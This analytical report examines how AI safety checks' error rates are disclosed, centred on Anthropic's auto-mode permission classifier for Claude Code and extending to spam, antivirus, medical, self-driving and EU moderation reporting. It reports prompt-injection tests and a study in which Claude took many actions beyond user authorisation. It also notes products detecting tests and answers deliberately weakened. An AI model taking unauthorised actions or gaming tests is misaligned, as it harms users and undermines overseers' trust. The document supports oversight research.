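Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

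| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Asking testers like these for approval as well as running the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Chance can't explain a gap this large, but the setting might explain some of it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had nothing of their own to lose. They may also have assumed, correctly, that approving a command would do no damage. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, the results may depend heavily on which ones it chose.

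Fatigue during the session explains only part of the testers' poor performance. Even early on, they refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and this fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, failed to recognise the danger in unfamiliar code, or not cared. Developers who know their own systems might refuse many more at first, although long sessions would probably wear them down too.

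The study's design also favoured the classifier. The test commands were "clearly dangerous", whereas the classifier's known weakness is judging whether a user has agreed to something. The testers were also working on somebody else's project, so knowing what they themselves wanted was little help in judging the commands.

An average also isn't much use for judging careful reviewers. Perhaps every tester read about one prompt in seven, or one tester in seven read everything and the rest read nothing. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results fit both explanations. If some testers were careful, the classifier would still have served them fairly well here, because it blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused. A reviewer who caught every clearly dangerous command would lose more protection by relying on the classifier alone, since it missed 11% of those commands.

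Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but noted the 11% figure and wanted more independent confirmation.

### Flagged sessions

Anthropic also studied harm in ordinary use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

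Unlike the tester study, this comparison involves real projects. But its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in either mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. The published percentages would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode. If the flagging rates were equal, auto mode would be much safer. The percentages also exclude harm that the safety systems never flagged.

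The two groups probably differed in other ways. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users had chosen their own mode, and those who tried auto mode early may have been more experienced. Auto mode also doesn't work with some older Claude models, so the manual group may include sessions with weaker models that made more mistakes. But auto mode allows longer sessions, which give Claude more chances to do harm, so the comparison may understate its benefit. Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by assigning new users to the two modes at random and counting serious harm per session.

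### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

A coding agent can also encounter prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

We can learn very little about auto mode from this zero, because the models themselves resisted almost all of the attacks without it. With the permission checks off, the attacks' average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

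Tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, are more informative about the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate does not apply to ordinary use.

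### An 81% miss rate

An independent test in April 2026 had produced far worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in a simulated environment, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer or restarting faulty services. Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

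| | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test, March | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier examined | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

Another Claude model labelled each action as authorised or unauthorised. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44, and Ji and colleagues calculated that changing the other six would barely affect the result.

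Actions that skip the classifier explain a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% miss rate. Auto mode can't block these actions, so every harmful one counts as a miss and no harmless one can count as a false positive. Including them raises the miss rate from 70% to 81% and lowers the false positive rate from 32% to 20%. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 harmless actions included any that skip the classifier. If they did, its 0.4% false positive rate is too low for the actions the classifier judges.

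Most of the difference comes from the tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately gave vague requests and placed things Claude was allowed to change next to very similar things it wasn't. Nearly every decision therefore depended on what the user had agreed to, which Anthropic had already found was the issue in most of its classifier's misses. Ordinary programming raises that question less often. Ji and colleagues say their rate isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's.

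The two tests took place within weeks of each other, so the product version probably explains little of the gap between their results. The version matters more when applying the April result today, because Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Ji and colleagues also tested only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The study also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. Many users might have approved the same actions, especially if two jobs had nearly identical names. In the study, Claude completed 29.7% of the tasks safely without any checks and 32.8% in auto mode, a difference of about four tasks out of 128, which could easily be chance.

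### Who gains and who loses

Whether the classifier is an improvement depends on how well a particular person reviews prompts:

share of dangerous actions caught = share of prompts read × share of dangers recognised when reading

Someone who recognises 95% of dangerous actions when paying attention would have to read 87% of the prompts properly to match the 83% catch rate from Anthropic's March test. Because the test included only 52 actions, the share they would have to read could be anywhere from 74% to 95%. Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, and few people can keep up that level of attention.

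Auto mode is therefore probably better for most users, who click through prompts or have switched them off, and worse for the few who read nearly everything. The harm to those careful reviewers would be greatest in work like the April tasks, where the danger is misunderstanding what the user wants. They can return to manual approval with a keystroke, so they are worse off only if they trust the new default. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

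A middle option between full manual approval and full replacement is for the user to take over the second stage's job and review only the actions the first stage flags. In the March test, the user would have been prompted for about one in 12 harmless actions and 93.4% of overeager ones. The person in the example above, if they read every prompt, would catch 0.934 × 95%, or about 89%, of the overeager actions, compared with 83% for the two-stage classifier. Someone who refused only 17% of dangerous commands, like the fresh testers, would catch 16%. Users can already do something similar by setting rules that make auto mode ask before particular commands.

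### Did the figures cause the change?

The published error rates probably weren't Anthropic's main reason for replacing human approval. The company wanted Claude to work for longer without interruption, and reported that business users who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more proposed code changes. When Willison questioned Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic at a conference, they said that almost everyone at the company was using auto mode by July. Wu also said that the company would publish its evaluations in the coming weeks. The plan to publish therefore came before the new default, but Anthropic would have had the same commercial reasons without publishing anything.

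The figures may still have made it easier to turn an option into a default, so it matters which ones Anthropic publishes. In March, it published a false positive rate and a 17% miss rate on a set of real overeager actions, which it said it would keep expanding. It updated neither rate in August, so readers can't tell whether the miss rate has improved.

It reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block, and called this evidence that auto mode was useful without slowing legitimate tasks. The figure doesn't support that claim, because mistaken blocks alone could account for it. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

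### The extension to other apps

Auto mode has spread since August. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code on every plan, although organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law still start with manual approval. The classifier now normally runs on the newer Claude Sonnet 5, but most edits within a project still skip it. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

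Newer outside evidence suggests that auto mode is modestly safer than having no checks. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found harm in 14.8% of test tasks under auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. However, the study used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so it did not test the shipped configuration.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Users who aren't programmers may find it even harder than the testers did to judge a technical prompt, which would strengthen the case for a classifier. But agents in those apps may also take different kinds of action. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but it published data only for Claude Code.

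## What should be published beside a headline figure?

A company could avoid gaps like the one in Anthropic's August figures for auto mode by publishing the same short report whenever it advertises a figure or changes a check. The report needs seven items, each of which would expose one way of weakening a check.

| What to publish | What it would expose |
|---|---|
| The miss rate and the false positive rate, both at the shipped configuration | A raised threshold, or an intervention that the headline figure leaves out |
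| The number of test items, where they came from, and the uncertainty | A good result from a small or easy test |
| Both rates for each type of harm and each group of users | A check that no longer covers some topics |
| Every check that was off during the test | A difference between the tested and shipped versions |
| A dated log of weakened checks, with the miss rate before and after on the same test set | Gradual loosening between reports |
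| A miss rate of 100% for any check that no longer runs | A layer that the developer or customer has switched off |
| The result of an outside test | Tests chosen to flatter the product |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already provides a model for some of this. It is a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of what AI models can do with chemistry and biology. The criteria cover the number of test items, the exact version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the uncertainty of each score, but not the error rates of filters. Only information in the report itself earns credit, so a company can't scatter the details over several documents. Many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet.

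### Both error rates

Even researchers often leave out one of the two rates. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed defences against attackers who plant false documents in the material a chatbot searches. For 12 of them, the developers had reported no false positive rate at the setting they used.

A report also has to define what counts as a block. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter that sends doubtful messages to a reviewer. If these referrals count as blocks, the filter caught 94.77% of attacks and had a false positive rate of 11.70%. If only outright refusals count, the figures from the same test run are 0.80% and 1.51%. A careless advertiser could publish the 94.77% catch rate beside the 1.51% false positive rate. The report should also include the share of all messages sent to a reviewer, which was 68.5% in this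 test and would make the filter impractical for most uses.

The study recommends publishing how often each final outcome occurred. For Fable 5, this would have included how often answers were deliberately weakened, which a refusal rate doesn't count.

Filters with many rules can also look better than they are when judged by the average rule's false positive rate. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested 23 rules for stopping dangerous actions, and counted how many harmless actions at least one rule would interrupt. If each rule wrongly flagged 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the whole filter would interrupt 1 − 0.99²³ of them, or about 21%.

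### Test items and categories

The harmless test items should resemble what ordinary users send. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, recommends measuring false positives on such traffic and measuring the catch rate separately for each family of attack, with false positives held to a strict limit. The report should also give fallback rates separately for different groups of users, because a low average can hide problems for some of them, such as the scientist whose "hello!" triggered a fallback.

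Figures for small categories need a warning label. When Meta has too few samples to measure a category's precision, it uses the precision of the next broader group. This is reasonable for estimating a total, but it could make a filter that works badly on a rare type of content look average.

Two companies' rates may still not be comparable, because each company chooses its own test items and definition of harm. Ranking products requires a shared test, like Virus Bulletin's for spam filters. Readers can still compare a product's rate with that of its earlier version, which they need to do to notice a weakened check.

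A more serious objection is that miss rates by category tell attackers where to aim. The company can limit this danger in several ways:

- It can publish a range, such as "5–10%", instead of an exact rate. It should fix the ranges in advance, or it could choose wide ones to hide bad results.
- It can delay the figure until it has repaired the weakness, with a deadline so that the delay doesn't become permanent.
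- It can give the details only to an auditor. McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out sensitive information if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, receives it and confirms this in the report. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly recommends publishing overall results and giving detailed evidence only to affected organisations and authorised reviewers.

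Attackers can learn much less from an overall miss rate than from the prompts that got through. They can also test a public chatbot themselves, so keeping the rate secret mostly withholds it from customers. Anthropic has published miss rates for auto mode and for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers, so it apparently didn't consider them too dangerous to share.

### Checks that are off

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without its safeguards. The report only has to label each result accordingly. The list of safeguards should include more than filters, since Anthropic, for example, also relies on access controls and safety training.

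A check that no longer runs makes no mistakes, so it tends to disappear from the statistics. The report should still list it, with a miss rate of 100%. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* similarly counts a miss when the AI service returns an error after being asked about a hazardous action. Under this rule, Turnitin would have to report a miss rate of 100% for AI-written documents of under 300 words, because it doesn't check documents that short.

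The company should also publish the combined miss rate of all the checks still running. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and a human reviewer who sees everything the filter lets through misses 20% of the harmful requests that remain. Together they miss 2%. Without the reviewer, the system misses 10%, five times as many. If the reviewer had always repeated the filter's decisions, the system would have missed 10% all along, and removing the reviewer would not have raised the miss rate.

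### The change log

Companies' accounts of their own changes are often incomplete. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise to test for dangerous abilities and act on the results. The developers' announcements and changelogs did not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes, and did not mention 30% at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The announcements and changelogs did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

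These percentages depend on judgements about what a promise means. A Claude model made the first pass through the documents, other model runs checked it, and no human except Zhu coded the changes independently. The percentages also describe promises rather than filters, but a voluntary log of weakened checks would probably have similar gaps, since the same companies would write it.

Zhu proposes requiring a list of every change, because readers can't learn what changed in a document from an explanation of why it changed. In one revision that Zhu traced in full, Anthropic's marked-up copy showed all five significant changes, but the company's shorter summaries clearly identified only three. Old versions should also stay online. Anthropic's changelog for another framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the description.

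For a filter, each log entry should give the date, the change, and the miss rate before and after it, measured on the same test items with the same labels. Otherwise, an easier test could hide the fact that the filter had become weaker. If the company has changed its rules, it should also report the miss rate under the old rules. Meta's figures would then show how much of the fall in hate speech removals came from rules that allow more content.

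A fixed test set becomes outdated as attackers change their methods, so the company can add new items every year and run both the old and the new filter on them. A developer can also tune a filter to pass a fixed set, and dealing with that requires an outsider who keeps some items secret.

### Outside tests and gaming

A published miss rate can become a target just as a false positive rate can. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reports that hospital report cards may have encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improves a death rate without improving care. A developer could similarly lower a filter's miss rate by testing it on obvious attacks. This wouldn't raise the false positive rate, so only someone who tests the filter on different attacks is likely to notice. Blocking almost everything would also lower the miss rate, but the false positive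 rate published beside it would reveal that.

An outside evaluator must be free to publish a bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests, as a compromise, giving the company a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions while the evaluators keep control of the text.

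Testers who depend on a company for work have a reason to be lenient with its products. Independent researchers don't, but many AI products' terms of service forbid or discourage the research needed to find weaknesses, according to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025). A company that wants credit for an outside test should therefore say who paid for it, who chose the test items and whether the tester could publish freely.

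### "85% fewer false alarms" as a report

Suppose two companies each advertise "85% fewer false alarms" for a filter that screens chemistry questions to a chatbot. One retrained its filter, and the other exempted all questions about pesticides. Both test their filters on 10,000 harmless requests from a week of ordinary traffic, 500 of them from professional chemists, and on 500 harmful requests written by outside experts. Of the harmful requests, 400 are about illegal drugs and 100 are about chemical weapons, and some of the chemical weapons requests mention pesticides. All the numbers are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

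| | Retrained filter | Pesticides exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked, before | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Harmless requests blocked, after | 1.2% (1.0–1.4%) | 1.2% (1.0–1.4%) |
| Chemists' harmless requests blocked | 6%, down from 60% | 6%, down from 60% |
| Harmful requests missed, before | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful requests missed, after | 3.6% (2.3–5.6%) | 12.0% (9.4–15.1%) |
| Drug requests missed | 3.5%, down from 4.0% | 3.8%, down from 4.0% |
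| Chemical weapons requests missed | 4%, unchanged | 45%, up from 4% |
| Checks that no longer run | None | Screening of pesticide questions: 100% missed |
| Checks off during the test | Account suspensions | Account suspensions |
| Outside test with 200 new harmful requests | 4% missed | 13% missed |

Both advertisements are true, since each filter now blocks 120 harmless requests instead of 800. But the second filter lets through 45 of the 100 requests about chemical weapons, up from 4. Even its overall miss rate of 12% understates the problem, because most of the test requests are about drugs.

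The report also limits what the first company can claim. Its filter missed 18 harmful requests instead of 20, too small a difference to show that it catches more. With only 100 requests about chemical weapons, a measured miss rate of 4% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

The 85% figure in Anthropic's announcement about Fable 5's biology filter counted all fallbacks, including correct ones, and Anthropic gave no sample size. Anthropic also said that experts inside and outside the company had commented on the new rules, but it didn't publish their comments.

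### Estimating misses

A developer can count the items its filter blocks, but the harmful items it allows look like all the others until somebody examines them. The most direct way to measure these misses is to plant items known to be harmful and count how many get through. Dranove and Jin report that many American motor vehicle departments similarly use anonymous tests to check emissions inspectors, because an inspector known for easy passes may attract more business.

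Planted items measure only the dangers testers think of. Suppose a filter misses 5% of planted attacks, but half of all real attacks use a trick that no tester knows and always works. If the filter misses 5% of the other half, its true miss rate is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 100%, or 52.5%. A product may also detect the test, as Tencent's did.

Random audits can find tricks that nobody expected. Reviewers label a random sample of the items that the filter allowed, and the developer scales up the result:

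estimated misses = share of the sample that is harmful × number of items allowed

miss rate = estimated misses ÷ (estimated misses + harmful items blocked)

Meta's prevalence estimates rest on a similar review of what users see. Such reviews need large samples because harmful items are usually rare. In the earlier example, setting B allowed 998,501 requests, and 500 of them, about one in 2,000, were harmful. An audit of 2,000 allowed requests would have a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones. By the 3/n rule, that result would be compatible with as many as about 1,500 misses, or a miss rate of 75%, although the true rate is 50%. Reviewers would have to check about 20,000 requests to find ten harmful ones.

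Reviewers' mistakes can also inflate the number of misses. If they wrongly labelled just one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, a full audit at setting B would report about 1,000 false misses, twice the number of real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss. The developer can save work by sampling more heavily from items that scored just below the threshold and correcting for this in the calculation, but it still needs some low-scoring items, because those include the attacks that evaded the filter completely. Auditors also have to read private conversations, which some users will reasonably object to.

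Incident reports show which of the filter's misses led to harm. For each reported harm, the company checks whether the filter had allowed the request behind it. The resulting count is a minimum, because many victims never learn what caused the harm and some reports arrive years later. The count can also rise only because reporting gets easier.

Two separate lists of misses allow a rough estimate of the total. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing animals. If users report 60 missed items, outside researchers find 50, and 10 are on both lists, then the users found a fifth of what the researchers found. If they also found a fifth of all misses, the total is 60 × 5 = 300. The method assumes that the two groups search independently. In practice both will tend to find the most blatant cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too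 low.

None of these methods is good enough alone, so a company should say which it used. If an audit finds many more misses than the planted tests predict, the tests are probably too easy.

### Why silence often goes unpunished

In theory, companies should publish all this voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes of apples who may stay vague but cannot lie. Buyers assume each box holds the fewest apples its label allows. They take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven, and they assume a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

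By this logic, a buyer should read "a false positive rate of less than 1%" as just under 1%, and an unpublished miss rate as 100%. Any developer whose filter catches something would then gain by publishing its miss rate. This argument is often called unraveling, because the best seller discloses first, then the second best, and so on, until only the worst has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result but noted that buyers must be able to tell when a seller is withholding something. With miss rates they may not be able to tell, since a company may never have measured its own. Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and sensible buyers infer that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A single headline figure is a similar case, except that many readers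 probably don't make that inference.

People also disclosed less in laboratory experiments than the theory predicts. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, people with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected the other side to react. Those expectations were accurate on average, which suggests that withholding information was often sensible.

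The theory assumes that buyers will pay for better quality, but when a safety filter misses a harmful request, the victim is often a stranger to the buyer. Customers may also want different things, so a high block rate may appeal to a school but would worry a chemist. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses how such uncertainty about an audience's preferences can keep a company quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may also hesitate to publish tests that make their safeguards look weak.

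A standard form would make omissions easier to notice, because a company that didn't give its miss rate would have to print "not measured" or "not published" beside its false positive rate. Buyers who care could then assume the worst, as Grossman and Milgrom expected. Other buyers would benefit only if companies had to measure the rate as well as publish it. Dranove and Jin warn that if companies must disclose whatever they find, some will look less hard. A drug company, for example, might run fewer studies of side effects.

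## Have reporting rules kept safety figures honest so far?

Several fields already have rules requiring parts of the minimum report. Most of these rules changed what people publish, but there is much less evidence that they made any safety check catch more problems.

| Rule | Asks for misses? | Covers the version users get? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Spam Track | Yes, with a curve | No | Ended in 2007 |
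| Antivirus testing protocol | No | Not reliably | Voluntary |
| STARD, for medical tests | Yes | Covers the test as studied | Voluntary, though many journals ask for it |
| California's disengagement reports | Only takeovers by drivers | Covers test cars | Replaced in April 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes, as recall | Yes | In force |
| EU code of practice for AI | Not as a public figure | Partly | Voluntary |
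| California's SB 53 | No | Partly | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Partly | Due to start in January 2027 |

### Spam research

From 2005 to 2007, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a Spam Track at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The organisers published both error rates for every filter because, as Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) explains, a developer can easily lower either rate by letting the other rise.

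They also published a curve showing a filter's two error rates at each threshold. Raising the threshold moves a filter along its curve, while a better filter has a curve with fewer errors of both kinds. Readers can therefore use the curve to tell a loosened filter from an improved one, which they often can't do from a single pair of rates.

The organisers also combined the two rates into one score by averaging their log-odds:

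logit(score) = [logit(false positive rate) + logit(miss rate)] ÷ 2, where logit(x) = log[x ÷ (1 − x)]

A lower score is better. These are three of the results in Cormack and Lynam (2005), in *TREC 2005 Spam Track*:

| Filter | Legitimate email blocked | Spam missed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| bogofilter | 0.01% | 10.47% | 0.30% |
| ijsSPAM2 | 0.23% | 0.95% | 0.47% |
| crmSPAM3 | 2.56% | 0.15% | 0.63% |

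Bogofilter had the best score in that test, although it missed a tenth of the spam. Given 10,000 emails of each kind, it would block 22 fewer legitimate emails than ijsSPAM2 but miss 952 more spam. That is better only if losing a legitimate email is at least 43 times as bad as receiving a spam email, and Graham estimated that it was ten times as bad. Readers could work this out because both error rates appeared beside the score.

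The TREC spam track did less to ensure that customers got the filter that was tested. *TREC 2007 Spam (and Email) Track Guidelines* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) allowed participants to submit up to four versions. But the coordinators ran the filters themselves on private email, so developers could not tune a filter to those messages.

The track didn't bind advertisers, and Sophos could still announce "zero false positives" in 2024.

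### Antivirus tests

Qihoo 360 sent laboratories a different configuration from the one its users got, so an effective rule would have to make the two match. According to AV-TEST's *Test Modules under Windows*, the laboratory installs home products with their default settings but lets manufacturers choose the settings of corporate products. This is only a partial solution, even for home products, because the laboratory's copy can have different defaults from the public one, as Qihoo's did.

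The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include antivirus companies and laboratories, had published testing principles in 2008. According to eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step*, the principles called for open and transparent tests and asked testers to publish the settings they used and disclose payments from vendors. They did not prevent the Qihoo case, because a tester can accurately describe the copy it received without knowing that users have a different one.

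AMTSO then moved toward formal standards, partly because of "several recent controversies in published tests", according to Jacob's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (2017). AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) sets out what testers and vendors must tell each other in public and private tests. It mainly governs fair procedure and doesn't prescribe which error rates to publish. The protocol had reached version 1.3 by January 2026, according to AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026).

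The testing company NSS Labs thought the protocol was unfair. In 2018 it sued AMTSO and three antivirus companies, alleging that they had conspired to boycott testers who didn't follow the protocol. NSS Labs dropped the case in 2019.

Nobody seems to have counted how often companies submitted special versions before and after the protocol, so its effect on cheating is unknown. The laboratories caught Qihoo and Tencent without the protocol.

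### Medical tests

Medicine has the longest record of measuring whether people follow a reporting rule. STARD, a checklist for studies of how accurately a test detects a disease, appeared in 2003 with 25 items and grew to 30 in a 2015 revision. Under STARD, researchers should report how many people with and without the disease tested positive and negative, which lets readers calculate both error rates. They should also give the threshold for a positive result and say whether they chose it before seeing the results.

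Daniël Korevaar and colleagues counted how many of the checklist's original 25 items researchers reported in 112 studies from 2012. The average was 15.3, up from 11.9 in studies from 2000 and 13.6 in studies from 2004. Reporting improved, but nine years after the checklist appeared, researchers still left out more than a third of the items on average.

Some of that improvement might have happened without STARD. In a 2008 study, Nancy Wilczynski compared journals that endorsed STARD with journals that did not, before and after it was published, and found no change in the quality of reporting. The study can't rule out a slower effect, but it suggests that a journal achieves little by recommending a checklist in its submission guidelines. To have more effect, editors would have to send back papers that omit the error counts.

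These studies measured how complete the papers were, and a fully reported test can still miss many patients. A hospital may also use a different threshold from the one in the study. STARD-AI, an extension for tests that use AI, appeared in 2025, so there is little evidence yet about its effect.

### Self-driving cars

For about ten years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report every year how often their cars left autonomous mode, an event the state called a disengagement. Journalists divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and ranked the companies.

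The Chinese company Baidu passed Waymo in that ranking within a year, going from one reported disengagement per 206 miles in 2018 to one per 18,050 miles in 2019. Better software, easier routes or a narrower view of which takeovers to report might each explain part of this 88-fold improvement.

The figure also made a company look worse when a test driver took over early as a precaution. Waiting to see whether the car would cope made the company look better, unless something went wrong. Companies such as Waymo and Cruise criticised the measure publicly, but no study seems to have examined how often the state's reports led drivers to wait too long.

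The California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted replacement rules on 28 April 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report takeovers in which the driver responded to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that kept the car from driving reliably. They no longer have to report precautionary takeovers, so they have less reason to discourage them.

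But somebody has to decide which takeovers were precautionary. If a driver grabs the wheel because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist, the car may have been about to fail or about to brake. A company that counts such unclear cases as precautionary will report fewer failures.

The new rules also cover collisions, miles travelled, driverless cars that get stuck, and hard braking, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Counting hard braking could give companies that want a low count a new reason to restrict emergency braking, as Uber did. The DMV had proposed that companies explain the cause of each braking event, but dropped this because it would take too much work. Without the cause, an emergency stop for a child looks the same in the reports as one for a plastic bag. Collision reports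 should reveal some of the cars that brake too little, but only after a crash.

The DMV dropped another proposal that would have helped expose weakened checks. Companies must describe their safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe, when they apply for a driverless permit. The draft rules would also have required a new version within 10 business days of any material change. Companies objected that "material" was unclear and that the work would be burdensome. The final rules require the description only with an application or when the DMV asks for it.

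Some of the rules took effect immediately and others are being phased in, so it is too early to judge their effect on how the cars drive.

### Social media in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. At first, each platform could choose its own measure. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) used the share of automatic removals that the company later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025.

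Meta's overall figure of 4.1% leaves out mistaken removals that Meta did not reverse, and it can't include harmful content that Meta missed. It is also lower than all 24 figures Meta gave for Facebook posts in individual EU languages, which ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall figure probably covers more than posts, but a reader who saw only that figure would badly underestimate the error rate for posts.

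Elsewhere in the same report, Meta did disclose some misses. Users complained 1,942,363 times about how Meta handled posts they had reported, and it then removed 190,252 posts. This count includes only misses that someone reported and then complained about.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required platforms to use a common reporting template since July 2025. Platforms must give accuracy, precision and recall (one minus the miss rate), describe their filters' settings, estimate how much rule-breaking content people see, and explain changes that affect how they calculate the numbers. Every version of a report must stay public for five years.

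The eight largest social media platforms first used this template in their reports for the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures in the first three columns below. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Miss rate | Implied harmful share |
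|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 48% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 27% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 13% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 7% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 5% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 6.2% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 1.4% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 99.85% | About 1% |

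Most posts are harmless, so Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% even though its filters missed 48% of the harmful content. As with the switched-off filter in the earlier example, a YouTube filter that never removed anything would have scored practically the same 98.9%.

The last column estimates what share of the items behind each platform's figures was harmful. If all three figures come from the same set of items, then

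harmful share = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The formula's denominator is the number of mistakes per harmful item. For X, the formula gives 0.0116 ÷ 0.0155, which means about 75% of the items measured were harmful. The share of all posts on X that break its rules is surely lower, so X probably measured its filters on posts that a person or system had already flagged. Its miss rate would then leave out harmful posts that nobody noticed. Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one set of items, though they could be averages over several filters.

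TikTok's figures support this reading. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review. TikTok's recall is also 93.8%, so the company seems to have divided its automatic removals by all the violating content it found. If so, its recall, like Meta's proactive rate, leaves out violating content that the company never found.

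YouTube's recall is hard to believe for a different reason. The company reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. If even half of them were automatic, a true recall of 0.15% would imply more than 8 billion harmful items in six months, so YouTube probably means something else by recall.

The template has produced a figure labelled a miss rate for every platform in the table, but at least some of these rates seem to leave out the misses that are hardest to find. Facebook and Instagram look worse than most of the others partly because their figures seem to come from a sample closer to ordinary posts, and ranking the platforms by recall would penalize them for that.

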